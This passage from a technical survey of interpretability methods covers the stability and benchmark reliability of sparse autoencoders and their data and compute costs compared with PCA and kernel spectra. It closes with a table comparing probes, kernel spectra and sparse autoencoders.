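SAEs have become more stable in other ways too. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of features were unstable in GPT-2 SAEs with the original penalized design, though these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity. They also built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across several runs. After brief further training, it was more stable than a standard SAE and explained nearly as much variance. Stability also clearly separated a trained GPT-2 from a random one, which interpretability scores had not done.

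Many SAEs use one vector, e, to detect a feature and another, d, to rebuild the activation, without tying the two together. If a single feature reconstructs an activation x exactly, then x = (e·x)d, and taking the inner product of both sides with e gives e·d = 1. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) enforces this condition for every feature. The change reduced the share of features that never activate from roughly 20% to near zero in small dictionaries, improved reconstruction and made dictionaries more similar across runs. The paper tests it only on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

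Some benchmarks are too unreliable to support such comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found two whose scores could fall as an SAE was trained longer. Brzozowski and Chung report results on one of these, which measures how well researchers can remove a misleading cue, so those results are weak evidence. Their evidence on reconstruction and unused features doesn't depend on that benchmark.

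The same audit affects the criticism of SAEs. On one Gemma SAE, Chanin found that scores from two single runs of the test for detecting a concept with one feature had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the 0.03 gap between trained SAEs and the random baselines may be too small for that test to detect. A version of the test with 113 data sets instead of 5 was the most reliable, though it still separated similar SAEs poorly.

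Defenders also argue that SAEs should instead be used to discover unknown properties (*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*). Like a kernel spectrum, an SAE is most useful when nobody knows which properties to look for.

### Data, cost and names

SAEs need much more data than PCA. Delisle and Tan estimated the first principal component from 50,000 activations but trained each SAE on five million, in 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations each. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens per SAE, which took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. For Gemma-2-2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, their dictionary had 73,728 directions. With separate vectors for detecting each direction and rebuilding the activation, an SAE of that size has about 340 million weights, while the covariance matrix for PCA has 5.3 million entries.

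Nonlinear kernels lose this advantage on large samples because their Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of inputs. For 100,000 inputs, the matrix has 10 billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. An SAE processes its data in batches and never stores a matrix of pairwise comparisons. Once trained, it can also process new inputs without comparing them with the original sample.

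The components found by either method are hard to name. A spectrum has fewer components to examine, but one eigenvector can mix several features, and Lin needed labels to pick out the best tangent-kernel directions in Gemma. An SAE feature has only one end to describe, but an SAE has tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions.

Descriptions of SAE features can be least reliable for the features that contribute most to the activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs and gave more weight to features that account for a larger share of the total activation. These dominant features were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8% of the activation on an input. The dictionary has thousands of features, so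 an average over randomly chosen ones would mostly miss these ten.

The table compares the two methods with probes. All three need interventions to show whether the network uses what they find.

| | Probe | Kernel spectrum | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Activations with labels | A similarity score for each pair of inputs | Millions of activations, no labels |
| Assumption | Someone has named the property in advance | Important patterns are perpendicular and have high variance | Each input activates few of many directions |
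| Output | One predictor per label | A ranked list of eigenvectors | Thousands of directions, usually unranked |
| Uniqueness | Unique for a ridge probe with a fixed penalty | Unique up to sign, unless eigenvalues tie | Varies with the random seed |
| Rare or weak properties | Detectable with enough labelled examples | Far down the spectrum | Often missing from the dictionary |
| Cost | A small regression for each property | One set of eigenvectors, expensive for large nonlinear Gram matrices | Hours of training for each layer |
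| Names | Supplied by the labels | Guessed from the highest and lowest scores | Usually written by a language model |
| Useful controls | Random labels, untrained network | Other kernels and samples, untrained network | Other seeds, random dictionaries, untrained network |
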